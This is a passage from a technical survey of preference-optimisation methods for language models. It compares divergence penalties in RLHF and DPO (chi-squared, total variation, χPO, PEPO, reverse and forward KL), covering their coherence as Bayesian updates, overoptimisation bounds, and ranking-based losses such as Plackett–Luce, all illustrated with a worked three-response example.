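With β = 0.25, the same calculation gives ratios of −1, 3 and 7, so response 1 would need a negative probability. The optimum instead drops response 1 and divides all the probability between the other two. This raises λ to 0.875 and gives the policy (0, 0.45, 0.55). The implicit rewards are now −0.25, 0.125 and 1.125. The gap between responses 2 and 3 is still correct, but the formula gives a gap of 0.375 between responses 1 and 2 instead of 1. The missing 0.625 is μ for response 1. Any reward up to 0.625 for response 1 would produce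 the same optimum, so we cannot tell from the policy how bad the response is.

The optimal policy therefore does not minimise a DPO-style loss built on this f′, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels. The implicit reward cannot fall below −β, so no policy can reproduce all three reward differences, and the policy that minimises the loss depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the minimum is at about (0, 0.42, 0.58). If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference policy, it is at about (0, 0.50, 0.50).

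The chi-squared penalty avoids the problem when β is at least the gap between the reference policy's average reward and the lowest reward. This gap is 0.5 in the example. A language model can produce nonsense with very low rewards, so meeting this condition might require a β so large that the policy can improve little on the reference.

### The truncated optimum

Although the reward is no longer recoverable, the optimal policy is still unique. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give the general solution for a finite set of responses and a strictly convex f with a continuous derivative:

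π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) ψ( (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β ),

where ψ(s) is zero if s ≤ f′(0) and (f′)⁻¹(s) otherwise. For chi-squared, this is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) max( 0, 1 + (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β ).

Responses with rewards below λ(x) − β drop out, and exactly one λ(x) makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is unique because the penalty is strictly convex. If two different policies were both optimal, an equal mixture of them would have the average of their expected rewards but less than the average of their penalties, so neither could have been optimal.

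Latham and Moharrami also solve for the optimum under a family of power divergences. In the notation of the previous section, this family extends the α-divergences to negative α, with chi-squared at α = −1. For negative α, f′(0) = 1/α, so the optimum drops any response whose reward is more than β/|α| below λ(x). This distance grows without bound as α rises towards zero, and reverse KL, at α = 0, is the first member of the family that never drops a response.

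Truncation also makes the optimum less sensitive to the reward. Latham and Moharrami study how to maximise one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum average reward. Their method adjusts a weight on the second group's reward until the policy meets the minimum. Under reverse KL, any change in the weight changes the policy if the second group's rewards differ between responses. Under a truncating penalty, the policy may stay the same over a range of weights, and their convergence results for KL do not automatically carry over. Similarly, in the three-response example, every β below 0.1 puts all the probability on response 3.

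### Total variation

Total variation uses f(u) = |u − 1|/2, which is convex but not strictly convex because its graph is two straight lines that meet at u = 1. The derivative is −1/2 below u = 1, 1/2 above it, and undefined at u = 1.

Moving a small amount of probability from a response at or below its reference probability to one at or above it adds β times that amount to the penalty. The move increases the objective only if the reward difference exceeds β. At the optimum, therefore, every response whose reward is more than β below the best has zero probability, the best response has gained the probability they lost, and the others keep their reference probabilities.

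With β = 1.5, the example's optimum is (0, 0.3, 0.7). With β = 1, response 1 still gets zero probability, but moving probability from response 2 to response 3 raises the expected reward and the penalty by the same amount. The policies (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0, 1) both score 1.1, as does every mixture of the two, so the optimum is not unique. It is also not unique when two responses tie for the best reward and β is small enough to justify moving probability to them.

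The reward cannot be recovered from the policy even when the optimum is unique. At β = 1.5, for example, the policy (0, 0.3, 0.7) is optimal for every reward that puts response 3 first, response 2 less than 1.5 behind it and response 1 more than 1.5 behind it. A DPO-style loss would also be unusable in practice, because the implicit reward is constant on either side of u = 1, which makes the gradient of the loss zero almost everywhere.

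### Coverage and overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score under a learned reward keeps rising while its true quality falls, because training moves the policy towards responses that the reward overrates. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that existing algorithms overoptimise because the KL penalty leads them to make poor use of a fixed dataset, not because overoptimisation is unavoidable when the dataset covers only some responses.

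Their argument depends on a coverage coefficient,

C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] = Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x),

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy favours responses that the reference rarely produces. In the example, a policy that always returns response 3 has C = 10. The coefficient is also 1 + 2D, where D is the chi-squared divergence from the reference, so penalising one is equivalent to penalising the other.

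Suppose the two responses in every training pair come from π_ref, and let ε² be the average squared error of the learned reward differences on such pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from another policy π is at most ε√C(π). A policy that exploits errors in the reward can gain about this much in apparent reward. A chi-squared penalty subtracts βC(π)/2, apart from a constant, and

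ε√C − βC/2 ≤ ε²/(2β)

whatever the value of C. The penalty thus limits the harm from reward errors even for policies that the data cover badly.

KL has no such property because it grows too slowly. For example, a policy might give half its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million attempts, and otherwise follow the reference. Its coverage coefficient is about 250,000, so the bound allows an average reward error of 500ε. The KL penalty is only about 6.2β, while the chi-squared penalty is about 125,000β. Raising β until KL prevented such shifts would also prevent improvements that the data support.

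### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues want the protection of chi-squared without its truncated optimum. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), adds the two divergences together:

f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 + u log u, with f′(u) = u + log u.

For large u, the first term of f′ dominates and the penalty behaves like chi-squared. As u approaches zero, the logarithm falls to −∞, so no response reaches zero probability and every μ(y) vanishes. The reparameterisation is then

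r(x, y) = β φ( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x), with φ(z) = z + log z.

Huang and colleagues call φ the link function, and it replaces the logarithm in DPO. As before, because φ is strictly increasing, the optimal policy determines the reward up to λ(x), which cancels in the loss. The optimal policy has no elementary formula, but one can write the inverse of φ with the Lambert W function, the inverse of w ↦ we^w.

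The table shows the effect on the example.

| Penalty | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | (0.002, 0.052, 0.946) |
| Chi-squared | (0.300, 0.450, 0.250) | (0, 0.450, 0.550) |
| Chi-squared plus KL | (0.446, 0.370, 0.184) | (0.074, 0.473, 0.452) |

At β = 0.25, the mixed penalty gives implicit rewards of −0.49, 0.51 and 1.51, so both gaps are again correctly 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, it also limits the ratio u for the best response to roughly 1 + R_max/β, compared with exp(R_max/β) under reverse KL.

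Huang and colleagues' guarantee is the same for any KL weight γ in (0, 1], but a small weight makes the reparameterisation fragile. With γ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, response 1 has an optimal probability of around 10⁻¹¹, and its reward can be recovered only from the exact value of that probability.

The second change to DPO is a limit on the difference between implicit rewards:

L_χPO = −E[ log σ( clip( β φ(u_w) − β φ(u_l) ) ) ],

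where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the winner and loser, and "clip" replaces any value outside the interval from −2R_max to 2R_max with the nearer endpoint. Without clipping, φ can become enormous for a long response whose probability has risen many times over. Once a difference passes the limit, that pair stops contributing to the gradient.

### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues compare the trained policy with any other policy π_c that one might have hoped to learn. Let J be the average true reward, n the number of comparisons and C the coverage coefficient of π_c. With high probability, and up to a constant factor,

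J(π_c) − J(π_χPO) ≤ A√(C/n) + βC + A²/(βn).

The first term comes from errors in judging π_c, the second from the penalty's pull towards the reference, and the third from overoptimisation. The best β for a given π_c makes each term about A√(C/n), so the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of π_c is proportional to C/ε². Theorists call this a guarantee under single-policy concentrability because it does not depend on the coverage of other policies. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the class.

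Choosing that β requires knowing C. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids this and works for every π_c at once, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to C instead of √C. The factor A is also large, since it contains e^(2R_max), which is about 22,000 when R_max is 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model. When one response wins almost every comparison, it is hard to estimate the size of its advantage from the labels.

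The theorem assumes that labels follow Bradley–Terry, that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, that the policy class contains the optimum for the mixed penalty, and that implicit reward differences within the class are bounded. The first assumption is essential. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences need not come from a reward function, no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind, however much data it receives.

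They also construct a case with four responses in which DPO fails. The safe response has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner does not know which is which. The fourth response has a reward of 0 and the remaining probability. With a fixed positive probability, n comparisons include neither rare response, so the learner cannot distinguish them from the data and may guess wrongly. Always choosing the safe response has C = 2, so a learner should at least be able to match it.

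With n = 100, β = 0.1 and a wrong guess, DPO's policy gives about 60% of its probability to the worthless rare response. Its average reward is 0.20, below the 0.255 of the untrained reference policy and well below the 0.5 of the safe response. χPO's policy gives the rare response about 3%, and its average reward is 0.47. A larger β helps DPO, but its smallest shortfall, near β = 0.2, is still about 0.08. As n grows, χPO's shortfall with a well-chosen β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while a more elaborate version of the construction makes DPO fail at every β.

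At β = 0.1, DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the data. The safe one's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.40, whereas χPO raises it to 0.93. Researchers have often observed DPO making preferred responses less likely during training. Here it does so because a restricted set of possible rewards forces the learner to extrapolate to responses it has never seen.

Another remedy for overoptimisation adds a supervised term to DPO that keeps probability on responses from the reference policy. Existing single-policy guarantees for this method require a convex policy class, meaning one that contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it. Other theoretical methods build a confidence set of plausible rewards and optimise against the worst of them. *Direct Preference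 Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes this approach as impractical for language models.

### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
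|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO are indistinguishable at the usual DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one pass. χPO does better when the penalty is weak or training is prolonged, conditions under which DPO collapses. However, χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 still falls by more than 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

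Comparing the methods at equal β favours χPO when the penalty is too weak, because χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to a KL penalty of the same strength. Its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. The results therefore show that χPO is less sensitive to a poor choice of β, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned. The best win rates in the table differ by only 0.7 points.

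### When the source of the data is unknown

χPO's guarantee requires the training responses to come from the reference policy, which often fails in practice. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to outside developers. A response can then be common under π_ref and absent from the data, and a penalty based on π/π_ref will not discourage the policy from relying on it.

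*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reverse-KL penalty and instead makes the reward more cautious. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. The loss includes an offset that makes every policy less confident in the recorded winners. In the theoretical version, this is equivalent to adding two imaginary defeats to the winner's record. PEPO then gives each response the lowest implicit reward any policy assigns it. Where data are sparse, these rewards tend to differ between policies, so the lowest is likely to be poor.

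The normalising constant becomes a problem again at this step because PEPO compares the implicit rewards of different policies, and each policy has its own constant. PEPO therefore estimates an offset for each policy and prompt from the policy's average log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), on responses in the other subsets. The final policy is proportional to the smallest of the adjusted probabilities. Exact sampling requires drawing complete responses and rejecting many of them, especially when the policies differ, so most of the experiments use a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

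Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee stated in terms of coverage by the unknown distribution that produced the data.

| | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training responses | The reference policy | Any fixed distribution, which may be unknown |
| Policies that the theorem covers | A general class that contains the optimum | A table with a separate probability for every prompt and response |
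| Quantity that the bound concerns | Average reward | Average reward less the KL penalty |
| Best dependence on coverage | Requires knowing C | Does not require knowing C |
| Result of training | One model | Several models, combined when generating text |

The restriction to tables is severe. PEPO's bound on the number of comparisons grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, and a language model has astronomically many possible responses. Even with one prompt and three responses, the theorem would need 19 policies to hold with 95% confidence, while the experiments used two or three.

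Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each method, at its best stage of training, beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, χPO 70.7% and DPO with a supervised term 69.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. DPO's win rate rose and then fell sharply as training continued, whereas PEPO's levelled off once it had enough policies. With the 7-billion-parameter models, adding more policies made the results worse because each policy had less data to learn from.

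These results support PEPO as a practical method more than they support its theory, which does not apply to models of this kind. PEPO combines several models at generation time while its competitors use one, and combining models can improve results for reasons unrelated to the source of the data. A fairer test would give χPO an ensemble of the same size. PEPO's output is also harder to train further, because it has no single set of weights to use as the reference for another round. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-style method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

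## Whether an optimum under another divergence is still a posterior

A posterior does not depend on the order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive. This gives a test for any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Suppose we train a policy on a reward r₁, then use it as the reference policy for training on a second reward r₂, with the same penalty and the same β. The rule passes if the result is always the policy that a single round on r₁ + r₂ would have produced from the original reference. Statisticians call such a rule coherent.

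Under reverse KL, two rounds of optimisation give the same result as one round with the summed reward. The two rounds multiply the probability of a response by exp(r₁/β) exp(r₂/β), which equals exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), and the two normalising constants combine into one. Forward KL does not have this property. The table shows the three-response example, with reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), β = 1, and rewards that add up to (0, 1, 2) in every row.

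| Training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| One round on (0, 1, 2) | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | (0.272, 0.248, 0.480) |
| Two rounds on (0, 0.5, 1) | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | (0.270, 0.306, 0.424) |
| (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 2) | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | (0.183, 0.259, 0.558) |
| (0, 0, 2), then (0, 1, 0) | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | (0.201, 0.372, 0.427) |

Under forward KL, splitting the reward into equal halves raises the probability of response 2 from 0.248 to 0.306. The last two rows use the same two rewards in opposite orders, and the probability of response 3 differs between them by 13 percentage points.

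### Why only reverse KL passes

Write u₁ = π₁/π_ref for the ratio after the first round and u₂ = π₂/π₁ for the ratio after the second. If the penalty keeps every response at a positive probability, the stationarity condition gives

r₁ = β f′(u₁) + λ₁ and r₂ = β f′(u₂) + λ₂.

If a single round on both rewards leads to the same final policy, the ratio of that policy to the original reference is u₁u₂, so

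r₁ + r₂ = β f′(u₁u₂) + λ₃.

Subtracting the first two equations from the third shows that f′(u₁u₂) − f′(u₁) − f′(u₂) is the same for every response to the prompt.

Bissiri and Walker (2012), in *Converting information into probability measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove that reverse KL is the only f-divergence that meets this condition for every reward and every starting policy. Two responses are enough for the proof. Pick any two positive numbers a and b, and let response 1 have a small reference probability t. The stationarity conditions supply rewards that make the first round multiply its probability by a and the second by b. Now let t shrink towards zero. Response 2 then holds nearly all the probability throughout, so both of its ratios approach 1, and for response 2 the expression above approaches −f′(1). It must have the same value for response 1, which means that

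f′(ab) = f′(a) + f′(b) − f′(1).

Apart from the constant, f′ turns multiplication into addition. The only increasing functions that do so are multiples of the logarithm, so f′(u) = k log u + f′(1) for some positive k. Its inverse is exp((s − f′(1))/k), an exponential. Integrating f′ gives

f(u) = k u log u + (f′(1) − k)(u − 1).

The last term averages to zero under the reference policy because u averages to one, leaving k times reverse KL. Bissiri and Walker also show that f cannot have corners if the penalty is coherent, which rules out the f for total variation.

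Penalties that drop responses fail more drastically. A response that reaches zero probability in one round cannot return in the next, because its new reference probability is zero. For example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0) sum to 2 for every response, so a single round on the sum leaves the reference policy unchanged. Under the chi-squared penalty with β = 0.25, however, a first round on (0, 1, 2) removes response 1 and a second on (2, 1, 0) removes response 3, so the final policy always returns response 2. In the opposite order, the first round puts all the probability on response 1 and the second cannot change it. The mixed penalty of χPO keeps every response but also fails the test, since its f′(u) = u + log u is not a logarithm.

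### The assumptions behind coherent updating

The requirement comes from work on statistical inference without a full probability model. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) considers a statistician who wants to learn about a quantity θ, such as a median, but does not know what process generated the data. A loss l(θ, x), for example |θ − x| for the median, measures how badly θ fits an observation x. The paper looks for a rule ψ that takes the loss and a prior distribution and returns an updated distribution, and it makes five assumptions.

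1. Updating on one loss and then on another gives the same result as updating once on their sum.
2. Restricting the prior to a set of values and then updating gives the same result as updating first and then restricting.
3. If the loss rises for the values in some set and stays the same elsewhere, the updated probability of that set falls.
4. A loss that is the same for every θ leaves the prior unchanged.
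5. Adding a constant to the loss does not change the result.

Under these assumptions, the updated distribution must be proportional to the prior times exp(−l). The published theorem covers a θ with three possible values. Bissiri and colleagues describe the extension to countably many values as straightforward and say that the general case needs more work. The assumptions also allow the loss to be multiplied by a positive weight w, which statisticians call a learning rate. In RLHF, θ corresponds to a response, the loss to the negative reward, and w to 1/β. Coherence therefore determines the form of the optimum but not the strength of the penalty.

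Unlike Bissiri and Walker's theorem, this result does not start from a divergence, so we can check other optimal policies against its list of assumptions. The forward-KL optimum satisfies assumptions 3, 4 and 5. A constant reward leaves the reference policy unchanged, λ absorbs any constant added to the rewards, and raising the reward of some responses raises their total probability. But the optimum fails assumption 2 and the order test. Suppose a developer decides to rule out response 3. If they remove it from the reference policy before training, response 2 gets a probability of 0.577. If they train on all three responses and then remove it, response 2 gets 0.477, so the order determines which of the two remaining responses is more probable. Under reverse KL, both orders give 0.576. The order matters under forward KL because λ depends on every reward and affects the odds between any two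 responses with different rewards.

Assumption 2 is stronger than it looks. It implies that the updated odds between two values depend only on their own prior odds t and, by assumption 5, on the difference d between their losses. Call the updated odds φ(d, t). The odds of value 1 against value 3 are the odds of 1 against 2 multiplied by the odds of 2 against 3, and this holds both before and after the update. So

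φ(d + e, ts) = φ(d, t) φ(e, s).

Setting t = s = 1 shows that φ(d, 1) turns addition of loss differences into multiplication. Since assumption 3 makes it decreasing, it must be exp(−wd) for some positive w. Assumption 4 then gives φ(d, t) = t exp(−wd), which is the exponential rule. This derivation doesn't use assumption 1, the order test, so with three or more responses, anyone who gives up that test must also give up at least one of the other four assumptions.

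These requirements suit information that comes as a score for each possibility, but other kinds of information can favour another divergence. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) considers statements such as "A is more likely than B", and requires that learning one not change the probability of anything outside A and B. Among the α-divergences, only forward KL has this property. Suppose we learn in the example that response 3 is at least as probable as response 2. The closest distribution by forward KL is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which leaves the probability of response 1 unchanged, while the closest by reverse KL is (0.634, 0.183, 0.183). The case for reverse KL therefore depends on the feedback being a reward that adds up across rounds.

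### The case for a wider meaning of "posterior"

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, argue that the name "posterior" should cover far more than the exponential rule. They start from the fact that Bayes' rule solves an optimisation problem, and they allow each part of the problem to vary:

q* = argmin over q in Π of E_q[ Σ_i ℓ(θ, x_i) ] + D(q‖π).

Here π is the prior, ℓ is any loss, D is any divergence from the prior, and Π is the set of distributions the statistician is willing to consider. The solution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior when ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is KL(q‖π) and q is unrestricted. The RLHF objective under any f-divergence has the same form, with −r/β as the loss, the reference policy as the prior and the policy class as Π. The forward-KL optimum is therefore a posterior in this wider sense.

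Knoblauch and colleagues argue that Bayes' rule relies on three assumptions that modern machine learning often violates: that the prior is worth taking into account, that the model of the data is correct, and that there is enough computing power to find the exact posterior. Each part of the template relaxes one of them. The prior for a neural network with millions of weights, for example, is usually a convenient formula that nobody believes. An update that multiplies by this prior carries its mistakes into every later stage, and coherence only ensures that those mistakes do not depend on the order of the data. A different divergence D can reduce the influence of a poor prior. Knoblauch and colleagues report that suitable choices improved predictions for Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes, both large models for which exact inference is impractical.

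Limited computing power also weakens the case for insisting on coherence. Ordinary variational inference searches a limited family of distributions, so approximating in two stages generally gives a different answer from approximating once, even with reverse KL. Training a neural network already gives up exact coherence in this way. A defender of the exponential rule can reply that an approximation still has a coherent target, which a forward-KL optimum does not.

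The argument from a wrong model is weaker, because the exponential rule already allows any loss. *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria* assumes that the model is inevitably wrong and replaces the usual loss with one that targets a more robust fit, while keeping the general Bayesian form of the update. The remaining argument, from a poor prior, applies only loosely to language models, because a reference policy is a distribution over texts and there is no single true text for it to be wrong about. Developers keep a model close to its reference because the reference writes fluent text and because learned rewards are unreliable far from it. If they think the reference gives good answers too little probability, they can choose a different reference, lower β or change the penalty, though only changing the penalty gives up coherence.

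### Changing the distance to a fixed target

Training with another divergence can also keep the posterior as the optimum. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, first fix a target distribution p and then train the model to minimise D_f(π_θ, p), an f-divergence that compares the model with p rather than the reference policy. For a reward, p is the usual posterior, proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If the model can represent p exactly, every strictly convex f has p as its optimum, and p passes the order test.

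| | f-DPO and similar methods | Go and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What f measures | Distance from the reference policy | Distance from the target |
| Optimum with an unrestricted policy class | Changes with f | π_ref exp(r/β)/Z for every f |
| Passes the order test | Only with reverse KL | Yes |

The choice of f matters when the model cannot represent the target. Suppose every policy in a class keeps the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 in their original ratio of 2 to 1. The target (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) lies outside this class. The policy in the class that minimises forward KL from the target gives response 3 its target probability of 0.343, while the one that minimises reverse KL gives it 0.370.

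Training follows the gradient

∇_θ D_f(π_θ, p) = E_πθ[ f′(π_θ/p) ∇_θ log π_θ ].

This is the usual reinforcement learning gradient with −f′(π_θ/p) in place of the reward. For reverse KL, the target's unknown normalising constant Z only adds a constant to this reward, which does not affect the expected gradient. For forward KL from the target, Z only rescales the gradient. For Jensen–Shannon, Z stays inside the logarithm, so training needs an estimate of it. Fixing the target therefore preserves the posterior but brings back the normalising constant that the DPO loss avoids.

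Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, including avoiding social bias, summarising accurately and writing code that compiles. The models had between 127 million and 1.5 billion parameters. No divergence was best on every task. Training with Jensen–Shannon often balanced alignment and diversity well, and it frequently beat training with forward KL by a wide margin, even on forward KL itself. Minimising forward KL directly should at least do well on that measure, so the result suggests that the difference comes more from how easily training finds a good solution than from where the ideal solution lies.

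Knoblauch and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about approximation. They prove that, within any fixed family, the distribution closest to the Bayesian posterior by reverse KL is the best one, and that other divergences give worse approximations. They judge approximations by the objective whose unrestricted optimum is the posterior, which differs from reverse KL to the posterior only by a constant. The theorem therefore does not establish which loss is easiest to minimise with noisy gradients, or which approximation scores best on other measures.

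Korbak and colleagues use work of this kind to argue that matching a target matters more to RLHF than maximising reward. Maximising reward without a penalty makes a model collapse, whereas an earlier method that minimises forward KL from a fixed target gives results comparable to RLHF without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. They also point out that keeping the target separate from the approximation distinguishes choosing a target that does not capture what people want from failing to reach a good one.

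### Consequences for training in stages

Under reverse KL, a developer can train for helpfulness and safety in either order with the same ideal result. If β changes between the rounds, the result is still a posterior, with r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ in the exponent. Repeating rounds on the same reward weakens the penalty if the reference is reset to the current policy before each round, unless β rises to compensate. Two rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.5, and ten rounds are equivalent to one at β = 0.1.

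Training in stages is still possible under other penalties. The order of the rounds matters only because the reference policy changes between them. If the developer keeps the original reference and trains each round on the sum of all the rewards so far, the last round has the same optimum as a single round on that sum, whatever the penalty. This requires keeping the earlier rewards available, whereas under reverse KL the current policy already contains all the information about them that is needed for the next round.

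It is also possible to combine policies that developers trained separately from the same reference. Under reverse KL, the optimum for r₁ + r₂ is proportional to π₁π₂/π_ref. Under the other penalties that keep every response, adding the two reparameterisations gives

f′(π₁₂/π_ref) = f′(π₁/π_ref) + f′(π₂/π_ref) + c(x),

where c(x) takes the value that makes the probabilities of the combined policy π₁₂ sum to one. The individual policies thus contain enough information for any of these penalties. The practical difference is that c(x) sits inside the formula, so even the relative probabilities of two responses are unknown until someone has found it. Under reverse KL, one can compare responses without computing the constant.

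Removing a reward is harder without coherence. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) studies how to remove a loss from general beliefs after an earlier update has incorporated it. Under reverse KL, another round on −r₁ cancels r₁, even if other rounds came in between. Under forward KL, training on rewards (0, 1, 2) and then on (0, −1, −2) gives probabilities (0.629, 0.173, 0.197), so response 3 ends with almost twice its original probability. Someone who knows the reward and β can still recover the reference exactly by multiplying each probability by (λ − r)/β, where λ is β plus the current policy's average reward. This works only for the most recent round, so removing an earlier reward means undoing every later round first and repeating those rounds afterwards.

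Even under reverse KL, imposing some requirements one after another gives a different result from imposing them together. Go and colleagues also consider targets for the whole distribution, such as having women make up half of the people in generated biographies. Suppose the starting policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the first requirement is that response 3 have probability 0.5. The nearest policy by reverse KL is (0.333, 0.167, 0.5). If a second round then requires response 2 to have probability 0.3, the result is (0.28, 0.3, 0.42), which no longer meets the first requirement. Imposing both at once gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The size of the adjustment for each requirement depends on the starting policy, so the adjustments cannot simply be added.

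The same problem can arise when developers collect new comparisons between rounds. The order test assumes that r₂ is the same whatever happened in the first round, but r₂ may depend on the first round's policy if developers retrain the reward model on that policy's answers. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) treats coherence as an axiom and extends the theory to losses that depend on the current belief. Such losses have to be added in a way that follows the sequence of updates, so the ordinary sum r₁ + r₂ is no longer enough to determine whether the updates are coherent.

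Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum. If the first round ends at a policy other than π₁*, the second round uses that policy as its prior. Even if the second round is optimised perfectly, each probability is still off by the same factor as it was after the first round, apart from renormalisation. Training in a different order can therefore produce a different model even under reverse KL. Under reverse KL, such a difference is evidence of incomplete optimisation, a limited policy class or rewards that changed between rounds, whereas under forward KL it would appear even if training were perfect.

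Failing the order test does not affect the f-DPO loss, because the derivation of that loss does not use coherence. The test also does not measure how good a policy is. A developer who trains only once, from one reference and on one reward, loses nothing in practice by choosing a penalty that fails the test.

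## Rankings, ties and other forms of comparison

Besides choosing the better of two responses, annotators can often rank several, pick the best of a set or declare a tie. DPO can use this feedback without changing the penalty, because its derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model only at the end, to convert rewards into label probabilities in the loss.

### Plackett–Luce DPO

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to exp(r), so

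p(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = Π_k [ exp(r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(x, y_j)) ].

In an appendix to the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues substitute the reparameterised reward, r = r̂ + β log Z(x), where r̂ = β log(π*/π_ref). Every exponential then becomes Z(x)^β exp(r̂). Within each fraction, the factor Z(x)^β multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. With a trainable policy in place of π*, the loss is

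L_PL = −E[ Σ_k log( exp(r̂_θ(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r̂_θ(x, y_j)) ) ].

For two responses, the second fraction is 1 and the first is σ(r̂_θ(x, y₁) − r̂_θ(x, y₂)), which gives back the ordinary DPO loss.

In the three-response example with β = 1, exp(r̂) is the ratio π*/π_ref, which is 0.464, 1.261 and 3.428 for responses 1, 2 and 3. Response 3 comes first with probability 3.428/5.153 = 0.665, and response 2 then beats response 1 with probability 1.261/1.725 = 0.731, so the ranking 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 has probability 0.486. The true rewards give the same probabilities. For example, response 3 comes first with probability e²/(1 + e + e²) = 0.665. An untrained policy has all three ratios equal to 1 and gives each of the six rankings a probability of 1/6. Training therefore lowers the loss on this ranking from 1.79 to 0.72.

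Developers often break rankings into pairs instead. Under Plackett–Luce, the order of any two responses in a ranking follows Bradley–Terry, so with unlimited data, DPO on all the pairs has the same optimum as the ranking loss. Training on pairs uses the data less efficiently, because it treats the pairs from one ranking as independent. In the example, independent comparisons would form a cycle 12.7% of the time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

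Keeping only the best and worst response is riskier. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies do this. If the order comes from noisy Plackett–Luce rankings, response 3 is ranked first and response 1 last e³ times as often as the reverse, so DPO learns a reward gap of 3 between them instead of 2. Its optimal policy becomes (0.167, 0.274, 0.559) instead of (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), as if the developer had chosen a weaker penalty.

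### When the normalising constant drops out

The normalising constant Z(x) drops out whenever the probability of the feedback depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, as it does under Plackett–Luce. This condition holds exactly when adding the same number to every reward for a prompt leaves every feedback probability unchanged. The constant adds the same term, β log Z(x), to every reward for a prompt, so it does not affect these probabilities.

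Choosing the best of K responses passes this test. Its probability is the first fraction of the Plackett–Luce formula, and the probability of a list of the top k is the product of the first k fractions. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the best-of-K loss to teach models to follow complex instructions. One response meets every constraint in the instruction, and several unranked responses each omit or violate some. The paper notes that this loss is the same as InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive learning.

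Random utility models also pass. They assume that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the highest total. If the noise doesn't depend on the rewards, only reward differences affect the choice. Independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, gives Plackett–Luce. Thurstone's older model uses normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then

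p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Φ( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/√2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replacing σ with this function gives a Thurstone version of DPO, but two drawbacks make it less attractive. With three or more responses, the choice probabilities are integrals that have no simple formula. The loss also reacts more strongly to wrong labels. In DPO, the weight on a pair that contradicts the implicit rewards never exceeds β, whereas here it keeps growing with the size of the contradiction.

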